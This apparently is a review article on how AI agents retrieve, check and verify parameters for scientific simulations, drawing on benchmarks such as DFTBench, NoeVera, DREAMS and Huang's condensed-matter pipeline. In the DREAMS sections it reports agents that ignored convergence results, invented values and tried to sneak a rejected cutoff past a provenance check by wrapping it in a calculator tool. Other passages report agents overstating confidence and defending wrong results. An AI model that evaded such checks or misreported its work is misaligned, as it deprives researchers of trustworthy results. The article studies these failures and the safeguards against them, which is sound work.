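| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 1.9 | 13.6% | 0.5 | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.3% | 2.4 | 21.6% | 0.9 | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0% | 1.6 | 4.5% | 0.6 | 53.8% |

GPT-5.2 had the highest pass rates partly because it used the most computation. It used 4.2 times the necessary computation at a tolerance of 1 meV and 14.3 times at 20 meV. The experts switched to much less demanding settings for the looser tolerance, and GPT-5.2 evidently reduced its own by far less. Even at 20 meV, the easiest version of the task, it missed the tolerance in three cases out of ten.

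Using more compute does not guarantee a pass, because an agent can raise the wrong setting. Suppose a crystal needs a cutoff of 60 rydbergs and a k-point mesh of 8 × 8 × 8. An agent that chooses 40 rydbergs and 12 × 12 × 12 uses about 1.8 times as much compute as the experts and fails, because the extra k-points cannot make up for a cutoff that is too low. This may account for some of the failures of models that used more compute than the experts, although Hu and colleagues attribute those of Claude Opus 4.5 to settings that used too little compute.

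Claude Opus 4.5 came first on special settings and last or nearly last on precision, so knowing which physics a material needs is apparently a different skill from judging how fine a mesh must be. Even its best score was only 21 of 39 materials right. Only the two Gemini models recognised any material that needed the correction for attraction between layers. No model scored above 6% on magnetic materials. Results for these materials also depend on the initial magnetic moments, and a poor choice can leave the calculation in a different magnetic state whose energy is off by far more than the tolerance.

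How accurate the models appear depends heavily on how they are graded. Hu and colleagues also report the average error in the total energy of finished calculations, which was 0.1% or less for five of seven models. But if a crystal's total energy is −100 eV per atom, a 0.1% error is 100 meV per atom, a hundred times the strictest tolerance. Those five models' lattice constants were off by 5.5% to 9.1% on average, whereas this functional typically differs from experiment by about 1%.

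The agent uses databases and a memory of its earlier calculations. It searches the memory for materials with the same symmetry and ranks them by composition, number of electrons and volume of the repeating cell. The memory stores settings from calculations that converged, which in DFT usually means that the electron density stopped changing as the program refined it. This also happens with coarse settings, so the agent may retrieve a cutoff that was too coarse.

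Hu and colleagues did not run the benchmark with the databases or the memory switched off. They only compared results with and without the instruction to estimate accuracy and compute use repeatedly before settling on a value, which cut GPT-5.2's compute use by up to a factor of 4.1 on some materials. The prompt also told the agent to avoid convergence tests and give an educated estimate. So the 47.1% measures how well the model, the databases and the memory together estimate parameters without feedback from the simulator.

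Running the missing comparison on 68 materials at three tolerances would cost about $10 in model calls, since GPT-5.2 cost about $0.05 per structural relaxation. The computer time to run the agent's chosen settings would be extra.

### When designers get a folder of papers

With no such comparison for DFT, the best evidence comes from neighbouring fields. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked six agents, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, to design machine-learning methods for six tasks, such as recognising bird species in photographs and forecasting weather measurements. Each agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and up to ten attempts per task. In half of the runs, the agent also received a folder of 24 to 81 entries containing the published papers and code for that task.

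This gives 36 pairs of runs that differ only in the folder. The run's best result was better with the folder in 20 pairs, worse in 15 and the same in one. Chance could easily produce that split, since 35 tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about half the time. Ten of the 72 runs matched or beat the best published result, five with the folder and five without.

With the folder, five of the six agents did better at sorting scientific papers by subject using citation links, but four of the six did worse on one of the two forecasting tasks. Each agent ran only once per task and condition, so even these patterns may be noise.

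One reason for the weak effect is that the agents hardly used the folder. They opened 5.4% of the references and consulted any of the three best-performing methods for the task in only eight of 36 runs. All the agents except MLEvolve also had internet access in both conditions, which would blur the comparison, but they searched online for existing methods in just two of 60 runs. MLEvolve therefore gives the cleanest comparison. Its results improved with the folder on two tasks and worsened on four.

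The agents had learned much of this literature in training. Yang and colleagues broke each method the agents designed into its main algorithmic choices and compared these with published methods. Of the agents' methods, 45.3% matched an existing method on every choice, and another 28.4% differed from an existing method in only one. A folder of papers adds little when the model already knows the standard methods. Models probably remember machine learning better than they remember a rarely used simulation program.

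The test also graded each method by its score on hidden data, and that score depends on all the choices together. The test is therefore good evidence on whether giving an agent papers improves its work, but weak evidence on whether reading the right paper leads an agent to a better choice.

### Search, a simulator or both

*NoeVera* (Guha Neogi, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) studied a task much closer to setting up a simulation. Companies that run language models for many users must configure the server software, whose settings interact. For example, processing more requests at once raises total output but can delay the first word of each user's response. A simulator called Vidur predicts how a configuration will perform, so an agent can look up advice, run the simulator or do both.

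All the systems ran on GPT-5.5 with the same collection of 2,627 files, including papers, manuals, code and measurements. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 1 against expert notes. The table compares the model alone, with one combined keyword and embedding search, with the simulator, and with both the search and the simulator. The last five rows split the decision tasks by type.

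| Kind of question (number of tasks) | Model alone | With search | With simulator | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and explaining evidence (17) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Technical decisions (17) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Comparing methods (3) | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Predicting the effect of a change (3) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Choosing the best configuration (4) | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
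| Troubleshooting (4) | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Designing an experiment (3) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Search helped more on questions about the literature, where it added 0.31, than on technical decisions, where it added 0.13. The simulator added 0.15 on technical decisions. Using both added 0.26, almost the sum of their separate gains, so each seems to supply something the other lacks.

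In the rows for single task types, search helped with comparing methods, and the simulator added nothing. For predicting the effect of a change, the gain was 0.08 from search and 0.38 from the simulator. Each row covers three or four tasks, so only the largest differences deserve much weight.

More elaborate retrieval did not improve the decisions unless the agent could use the simulator. Guha Neogi and colleagues tested three systems that build networks of linked facts, an agent that searches in a loop, and their own system, NoeVera, which condenses the files into a structured knowledge base. Without the simulator, all five scored between 0.46 and 0.48. With it, the looping agent scored 0.66 and NoeVera scored 0.73.

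The comparison favours the simulator in one respect, because the reference answers for the decision tasks come from Vidur, the same simulator the agent runs. The researchers checked 18 of the 22 numerical references against measurements on real servers and revised tasks where the two disagreed. In a scientific simulation, the same advantage would be fair for numerical settings but misleading for model choices, because a convergence test can settle only the numerical settings.

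Stored results saved computation more than they improved decisions. When the researchers removed a grid of earlier Vidur runs from NoeVera's knowledge base, the system's average score fell by only 0.01, but it ran the simulator 3.4 times per question instead of 1.6. In a separate search for the best configuration in four scenarios, NoeVera needed a median of six simulator runs to come within 5% of the best. A standard optimisation algorithm needed nine, and an agent with the simulator but no knowledge base needed 15. The grid may already have covered those scenarios, so the search does not show how much the papers and manuals contributed.

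### Reusing an earlier result

In another experiment, Guha Neogi and colleagues measured the effect of retrieving a single result. They ran eight investigations with the simulator, stored each finding, switched the simulator off and asked follow-up questions. The finding applied to some of these questions. The others were traps that looked similar but involved a different processor, model size or workload.

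| How the system stored the finding | Score where it applied | Wrongly reused in traps |
|---|---|---|
| Not stored | 0.68 | – |
| As an ordinary passage of text | 0.70 | 33% |
| As a record with its conditions | 0.77 | 8% |

An ordinary passage barely helped where it was relevant, and in a third of the traps it led the system to recommend a configuration that did not apply. With the record, software compared the stored hardware, model and workload with those in the question before the finding reached the agent. Each rate comes from 36 answers, so 33% is 12 answers and 8% is three. A database of simulation settings that omits the pseudopotential or the treatment of hydrogen bonds has the same problem as the ordinary passage, because software cannot compare those conditions with the ones in the question.

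### Two further comparisons, in biology and software

Retrieval clearly helped an agent that tests models predicting how cells respond when researchers alter their genes. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent, which finds the parts of a model that matter most by removing one part at a time, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it performs. The agent can search notes that software prepared from papers and code in the field.

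With this search, the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, named 93.3% of the parts that experts had listed as the five most important in each of three models. Without it, the agent named 70.0%, and the share of tasks it completed without help fell from 88.9% to 70.2%. Choosing the important parts is the kind of technical judgement that retrieval might improve, and the gap is large, but it amounts to only about three or four of 15 answers. The notes also covered papers about the same kind of model, and these papers may discuss which parts matter.

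When Xia and colleagues had the agent choose its experiments at random instead of concentrating on those that had proved informative, its accuracy fell to 53.3%, a bigger drop than removing the search caused. As with NoeVera, much of the benefit came from experiments the agent ran itself.

Jarmak reports a much smaller effect of better search in software engineering. On 370 tasks in large codebases, including the Linux kernel and Chromium, one version of the agent read the code with ordinary file tools and the other reached the same code through a search server. The search server found at least one needed file in 56% of tasks, against 33% with the file tools, and the share of relevant files among the first ten results rose from 9.5% to 31.3%. The average task score rose by 0.035. Both versions could look things up, so the experiment doesn't measure what an agent would lose with no access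 to the code.

### Questions whose answer must be found

The results differ when a question has one obscure factual answer. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight models on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus. Human annotators had marked the documents that contain each answer, so the researchers could check whether an agent's searches had returned one.

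On 366 questions, some of the agents found such a document and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for those that did not. The agents' own knowledge was almost no help on these questions, by design.

These two figures do not come from the same model tested with and without search. Stronger models write better queries and also reason better, which could explain part of the difference. Liu and colleagues estimate that finding the right documents accounts for 56% to 60% of each stronger model's lead over the weakest model on the same questions.

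Searching more did not by itself lead to more correct answers. GLM 5.1, the most accurate model at 74.1%, made a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b made 33 and got 38.0% right. Depending on the model, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches found no new evidence. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as the successful ones.

The researchers also gave the marked documents to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, without asking it to search, and it answered 87.5% of the questions correctly. This measures how well a model uses documents separately from how well it finds them, and a similar test would be useful for simulations. Researchers could give an agent the correct manual page, or the paper with the best evidence on a functional, and compare its choice with the ones it makes from memory and after its own search.

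### Where search should help

Whether retrieval improves a choice depends on how often the model is right in four situations:

- m is the chance that it chooses correctly from memory, with no search.
- r is the chance that a search returns a useful passage.
- u is the chance that it chooses correctly after reading that passage.
- m′ is the chance that it chooses correctly after a search that returned nothing useful.

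With retrieval, the chance of a correct choice is

r × u + (1 − r) × m′

If a failed search does no harm, m′ equals m and the gain over memory is r × (u − m). Better search can enlarge a gain, but it cannot create one where reading the right passage is no better than remembering. The following numbers are invented to show the range, with r = 0.7 and harmless failures:

| Choice | From memory (m) | After a useful passage (u) | With retrieval |
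|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword of a rarely used command | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Time step of a very common type of simulation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Energy cutoff for an unfamiliar crystal | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.49 |

If irrelevant results distract the model in the last case and lower m′ from 0.45 to 0.35, the chance with retrieval falls to 0.46 and the gain almost disappears.

The measured effects fit this pattern, as it is harder for an agent to change code correctly than to repeat a fact. In Liu and colleagues' factual test, the difference between finding and not finding the document was 72 percentage points. In Jarmak's comparison, the search server found a needed file in an extra 23% of tasks, and the average score rose by 0.035. If the whole improvement came from those tasks, each gained about 0.15 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, roughly a fifth of the effect in the factual test.

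Search should therefore help most with rare options, recent facts and exact values, such as the syntax of a little-used LAMMPS command or a change to the software after the model's training ended. A model might recall the force-field constants for water, which appear in thousands of papers, but probably not those for a solvent that one group modelled last year. In each case a document states the answer, and the agent mainly has to copy it with the right unit and definition.

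Retrieval should help less with choices that depend on the system and the tolerance. A document gives the cutoff for the agent's own crystal, pseudopotentials and purpose only if someone has already done the same calculation. GPT-5.2's results on DFTBench show that such estimates are hard even for a model that knows a lot about DFT. A document can still supply a method, which the agent must then carry out with its own simulator. In one case, a description of an established procedure brought an agent's melting temperature for aluminium close to the accepted value for its force field.

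Retrieval may help with some model choices more than others. Papers on similar oxides can show whether a material is likely to need a Hubbard U. The models on DFTBench got such special settings right for at most 54% of the materials, so a search could improve on memory. Papers are less useful for choosing the size of U, which depends on the projectors and pseudopotentials in the agent's own calculation.

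## How can an agent check a value before relying on it?

An agent can test a numerical setting from a document in the simulator it is about to use. Units, definitions and model choices need other checks, such as comparing a result with a published one, recording where each number came from, or estimating the answer by hand.

### A convergence test that starts from a published cutoff

Suppose an agent finds a paper that used an energy cutoff of 50 rydbergs for a similar crystal. It computes the energy of its own crystal at 50 rydbergs, at one lower cutoff and at several higher ones, and keeps every other setting the same. These numbers are invented but typical:

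| Cutoff (rydbergs) | Energy above the 90-rydberg result (meV per atom) | Cost relative to 50 rydbergs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 9 | 1.0 |
| 60 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 70 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 90 | 0 (reference) | 2.4 |

The agent picks the lowest cutoff whose energy is within the tolerance of the reference. Under Hu and colleagues' tolerances, the published cutoff of 50 rydbergs is enough for coarse screening (20 meV) and ordinary structures (10 meV). Deciding which of two crystal forms is more stable (1 meV) requires 70, so the paper's cutoff may have suited its own purpose but be too low for the agent's.

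The highest cutoff tested has to be high enough to serve as a reference. If the agent had stopped at 70 rydbergs, the 60-rydberg energy would be 1.7 meV above the reference, which is outside the strictest tolerance. The agent would have no basis for reporting 70 as converged, because it would have compared 70 only with itself. In this example 70 is converged, but the agent can find that out only by running 80 and 90.

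The six calculations together use about as much compute as nine runs at 50 rydbergs. In a study of 200 similar calculations at 70 rydbergs, they add about 3% to the total. Skipping the test and running everything at 90 rydbergs to be safe would add more than 40%. The test is much harder to justify for a single calculation, since it uses more than five times as much compute as the calculation.

### An agent that runs its own convergence tests

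*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that run these tests with Quantum ESPRESSO. One agent plans the study and assigns the steps to others, which in the current version run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The language model proposes the cutoffs to try and the tolerance. Ordinary software, rather than the model, then reads the energies and selects the setting that needs the least computation among those whose energies are within the tolerance of the finest setting's.

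The researchers tested the system on Sol27LC, a set of 27 single-element crystals. The request named only the element and the crystal structure. For each crystal, the agents found a cutoff and then a k-point spacing that met a tolerance of 1 meV per atom. They computed its energy at five slightly different sizes and fitted a curve whose minimum gives the lattice constant.

Wang and colleagues' Sol27LC results, obtained with convergence tests, differed from a human expert's calculations by about 0.5% on average, with the largest differences for germanium (1.3%) and tin (1.6%). On DFTBench, where models had to estimate their settings without such tests, five models were off by more than ten times that average, but the materials were more varied and often harder. Wang and colleagues did not run Sol27LC without convergence tests, so nobody has measured how much of the accuracy comes from the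 tests.

The agents' lattice constant is closer to experiment than the expert's in 25 of the 27 crystals, but this does not mean that the agents did better. The functional, PBE, makes most crystals slightly too large, and a precise calculation should reproduce that error. A numerical mistake that shrinks the crystal would hide this error and make the result look better.

### Checking where each value came from

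A convergence test helps only if the agent uses its result. During development, Wang and colleagues saw agents ignore convergence results, invent values and try to get around the software's refusals, so they added a provenance check that traces each number to its source.

The system stores the output of every tool in a registry, under an identifier that the agents cannot alter. Human experts list the sensitive parameters, such as the cutoff and the k-point spacing. When an agent enters one of these in a later step, it must cite the output the value came from and give a reason for using it. The system then makes four checks:

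- Software confirms that the cited output exists.
- Software confirms that the value matches the one on record.
- A language model judges whether the source is of the right kind. It should reject a k-point spacing justified by a cutoff test, or one that an agent tested at a much lower cutoff than the present one.
- For steps that combine several results, a language model also judges whether the inputs are consistent with one another.

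If a check fails, the tool does not run, and the agent receives the reason. When the agent writes its report, another judge traces the final number back through every calculation behind it.

A source here means an output of the agent's own tools, so a cutoff from a paper can't by itself support a final result. The agent may use the cutoff provisionally but must test it before relying on it. If only a paper can supply a value, such as a force-field constant, the agent would need to check it against the text, using something like the rule in Sharma's audit that the paper must contain the quoted sentence.

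In the hardest task, for example, the agents had to find out how much more strongly carbon monoxide binds in a hollow between three atoms of a platinum surface than on top of a single atom. They tried cutoffs from 40 to 80 rydbergs, but the energy did not settle, so the selection tool returned no value. An agent then tried to get 80 into the registry anyway by passing it through the calculator tool, first as `x0`, which returns its input unchanged, and then as `x0 * 1.0`. The judge rejected both attempts.

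The agents provisionally kept a cutoff of 80 rydbergs while they tested the thickness of the platinum slab. The judge of that report flagged the cutoff as untested. The agents then tested further cutoffs from 85 to 100 rydbergs, chose 95, and repeated the k-point and slab tests at that value.

### What the provenance check changed

Wang and colleagues ran the platinum task at least three times with the check and three times without it. They scored each run against a list of 26 essential steps.

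| Measure | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Steps carried out | 100% | 100% |
| Steps carried out correctly | 81% | 100% |
| Error in the final energy difference, against a human expert | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Tokens used | 1.8 million | 23.9 million |

Without the check, the agents made mistakes when testing slab thickness and the empty space above the surface. In one run they compared the total energies of slabs with different numbers of atoms, which can't show convergence, and chose an untested thickness as a compromise. The final number was right partly because errors cancelled when the agents subtracted one energy from another. The check improved the agents' work but hardly changed the answer, and the study gives no example of a wrong final result that it prevented. The rise from 81% to 100% is also partly due to the design, since a run can't pass the check until its tests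 have converged.

An agent's score depends on which steps the researchers count. The University of Michigan's *DREAMS* describes an earlier version without the provenance check and reports that it got 100% of steps correct on the same task. The percentages for all three systems it compares fit a list of 21 steps instead of 26. The earlier scoring probably left out the steps that the agents were getting wrong.

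The judges make mistakes too. The researchers tested them on 145 tool calls based on real runs, each either sound or containing one planted error. Claude Opus 4.8, which the system uses as its judge, missed five errors and objected to two sound calls. The five Claude models tested made between four and 17 mistakes each. The researchers had tuned the judges' rules on similar scenarios, so the judges may miss unfamiliar errors more often.

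Even a complete record of sources would not make the platinum result correct. The calculation favors the hollow site for the CO molecule by 0.108 eV, and the human expert's calculation also favors the hollow. Experiments find the molecule on top of a platinum atom, a mismatch chemists call the CO/Pt(111) puzzle. The agents also repeated the calculation with 2,000 variants of a related functional. The preference for the hollow averaged 0.12 eV with a standard deviation of 0.01 eV, so the spread did not indicate that the molecule actually sits on top. Wang and colleagues conclude that functionals of this type are unlikely to match the experiments. The numerical settings were all sound, and the error came from the choice of functional.

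### When an agent has the published value and doesn't compare

Comparing a result with a published one can expose errors that a convergence test misses, but an agent may have the published number and not use it. Huang found this in the condensed-matter research pipeline discussed earlier for its own rules on the Hubbard U. The pipeline's agents started with 11,083 recent papers, chose a research question, ran the calculations and wrote a manuscript in about six days. They worked in 47 separate sessions that shared only files, and consulted the literature 2,162 times, mostly while choosing the question and testing their methods.

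One test concerned manganese telluride (MnTe), a material in which the magnetic moments of the atoms cancel. The orbital motion of its electrons still produces a small net magnetism, called the orbital magnetization. A 2026 paper by Ye and colleagues gives its value as 0.176 Bohr magnetons (a standard unit of magnetism) per repeating cell of the crystal.

The agent's first result was about 0.43, or 2.44 times the published value. The agent declared high confidence because the components that the crystal's symmetry forbids were close to zero. That check was valid, but it cannot reveal an error in the size of the allowed component.

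The agent withdrew its confidence only after a review in a new session, with instructions to look for problems and compare each result with published values. A helper agent found the 0.176, and the comparison showed that the result was too large and had the opposite sign. The agents then adjusted their settings until the result was within 10% of the published value. When they repeated the calculation with a finer mesh of k-points, 16 × 16 × 16 instead of 12 × 12 × 12, the result changed by 70%. The agent refused to certify it, and the manuscript reported the uncertainty.

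Huang also ran the pipeline without the stage in which the agents reproduce published results. This run inherited all the rules and notes from the first. Its literature search found the paper by Ye and colleagues, and the agent copied the 0.176 into its files. The agent then computed 0.066, which is 2.7 times too small, and did not compare the two numbers during four rounds of critical review.

In the last round, the agent varied an energy limit that should have had little effect. The magnetization fell from 0.140 to 0.005 when the limit rose by one electronvolt, but the agent described this as a broad plateau and kept its conclusions.

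Huang concludes that agents need a stage that forces a numerical comparison, because having the reference and a reviewer was not enough. This conclusion rests on one run of each kind, and another pair might differ. The two runs also suggest a simpler remedy, which Huang did not test. Software could look up the stored reference value and stop the run if the new result differs from it by more than a chosen factor.

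### Why agreement with one paper is not proof

After the first run, Huang found that the published 0.176 was probably not converged either. To compute the orbital magnetization, the program replaces the electrons' waves with a smaller set of functions centred on the atoms. The user chooses an energy window in which the smaller set must reproduce the original states exactly. The result should stay the same as the window is shifted over a range of about one electronvolt. For MnTe it was stable over only about 0.1 electronvolts, and Huang now attributes the published number to a particular choice of window and functions. The full account is still in preparation, so this reversal rests on a short note added to the paper.

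The agents had therefore adjusted their settings to match a doubtful number. Huang writes that agreement with a single reference shows "consistency with published literature, not truth". Two calculations can agree because they use the same functional or window, or because they contain the same mistake.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when the agent has tuned its settings to produce it. Across Huang's two runs, the computed magnetization ranged from 0.005 to 0.43, depending largely on numerical choices. When the settings can change a result that much, some combination will match almost any published number in the range.

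The pipeline had no procedure for questioning the reference. Its instructions told the agent to suspect its own code first, then its input parameters, then the program version, and the paper only as a last resort. This order is usually sensible because a newly written script is more likely to be wrong than a published calculation. But here the agent had a list of symptoms that suggested the reference was wrong, and its instructions did not allow it to investigate them.

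Several checks don't depend on the disputed number:

- **Vary a setting that should not matter.** The denser mesh and the shifted energy window both exposed the problem in MnTe, and neither needed a reference value.
- **Repeat the procedure on a well-studied case.** The agents also computed the orbital magnetization of iron, which has an established value. Success there shows that the procedure works, although MnTe turned out to need a denser mesh than iron does.
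- **Use references from separate groups.** The pipeline tracked seven published values for different quantities. Four ended within tolerance and three agreed only roughly. For this property of MnTe, however, the agents had a single published value.
- **Compare with a measurement.** This is the only check on the list that can expose an unsuitable functional, as the platinum example shows.

An agent can also test its expectations by running the calculation. In the companion study of published papers, Huang's agent examined a design for a very small transistor. It expected that a more accurate functional, which gives a larger band gap, would make the transistor switch off more sharply. The gap rose by 69%, but the switching became 11.5% less sharp, and the agent recorded that its expectation had been wrong.

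### A wrong value behind plausible plots

*False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes the consequences of not recalculating a number. A researcher with no training in fluid mechanics used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to simulate, in MOOSE, the growth of graphene (a one-atom-thick sheet of carbon) on copper in a tube furnace. The researcher built the simulation in six stages, from temperature alone to the full chemistry, and each stage had to pass a test before the next began.

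In the third stage, GPT set the speed of the gas entering the tube to 14.6 metres per second instead of the correct 3.45. The test for that stage checked whether the gas in the middle of the tube moved twice as fast as the gas at the inlet, as it does in smooth flow through a round pipe. This ratio is the same at any inlet speed, so the wrong value passed. It stayed in the model through three stages and 13 further prompts. Chiang and He call this silent drift.

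A short calculation would have caught it:

v = Q × (p₀/p) × (T/T₀) / A

Q is the gas flow at standard conditions, here 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute, or 1.675 per second. The furnace pressure p is about 950 times lower than the standard pressure p₀, so the gas expands about 950-fold. Warming it from the standard 273 K to the inlet's 300 K expands it by another 10%. Dividing the expanded flow by the tube's cross-section A, 5.07 square centimetres, gives a gas velocity of 345 centimetres per second.

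Chiang and He do not explain where 14.6 came from. The same formula gives that value at 1,273 K, the furnace temperature, so GPT probably used the right formula with the temperature from the wrong part of the tube. The plotted flow looks normal at either speed.

Plots are a weak safeguard for agents. In the 61 sessions Huang inspected, no agent opened a figure it had just made, noticed a problem and redrew it.

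The study's other failure, which Chiang and He call a false summit, is a simulation that converges and looks plausible but solves the wrong equations. In one of Claude's versions, graphene covered 98.5% of the copper within half a second. Chiang and He put the expected time at around 100 seconds, and the deposition rate they list for two of their final models implies nearly 900. When the researcher questioned the result, Claude defended it three times, each time with a more detailed argument about how fast the reaction was compared with the gas supply. One of the real causes was an inverted formula for gas density.

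The recommended tests have a known answer, so an agent can't explain away a wrong result. With all reactions switched off, for example, the methane concentration should be the same at both ends of the tube. A faulty transport equation instead reduced the concentration to as little as 27% of the inlet value, in a pattern that looked like real chemistry.

Guidance from the literature helped but did not replace these tests. Both agents received short instructions drawn from publications, such as which form of the transport equation to use. In the last stage, the number of prompts fell from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. Claude's false summit happened with those instructions in place. These results come from one researcher working on one problem, and practice may explain part of the drop if the runs with literature came later.

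### What checking costs

A check is worth its cost C if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the value is wrong enough to matter, d the chance that the check reveals it, and L the cost of relying on a wrong value. Suppose the main calculations will take 1,000 processor-hours and a convergence test takes 30. If a retrieved cutoff is too low 20% of the time and the test catches 90% of such cases, the test saves 180 hours on average. If the value is wrong only 2% of the time, it saves 18 hours and isn't worth running on these grounds alone.

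For an error that crashes the program, L is little more than the time and computing needed for another run. For a silent error, it includes all later work that builds on the result, so checks are most valuable where no error message will appear. The same reasoning favours the quickest checks. Chiang and He's researcher could have recalculated the gas speed in a few minutes, and comparing 0.066 with 0.176 would have added almost no time to Huang's agent's run, which took days.

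Reviews by a language model cost more. In the platinum task, the provenance check added about 22 million tokens, or roughly $66 for one energy difference at an illustrative $3 per million tokens. Paimon's critic is a smaller check that reviews a script once before the agent submits it. Stored results can reduce the number of simulator runs that checks require. NoeVera needed fewer than half as many when it had a grid of earlier runs.

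The platinum study also shows that a strict rule can create extra work even when the value is fine. The agents had used 12 Å of empty space above the surface throughout, and the judge rejected the final report because nobody had tested that width. When tested, every width from 10 to 18 Å gave nearly the same energy. The agents then repeated all the final calculations at 10 Å, the width that needed the least computation. Wang and colleagues argue that such a test is worthwhile in a campaign of thousands of calculations, where one untested setting affects every result. Users can switch off individual layers of the check, and the researchers suggest running quick explorations without it if someone will check the answer independently.
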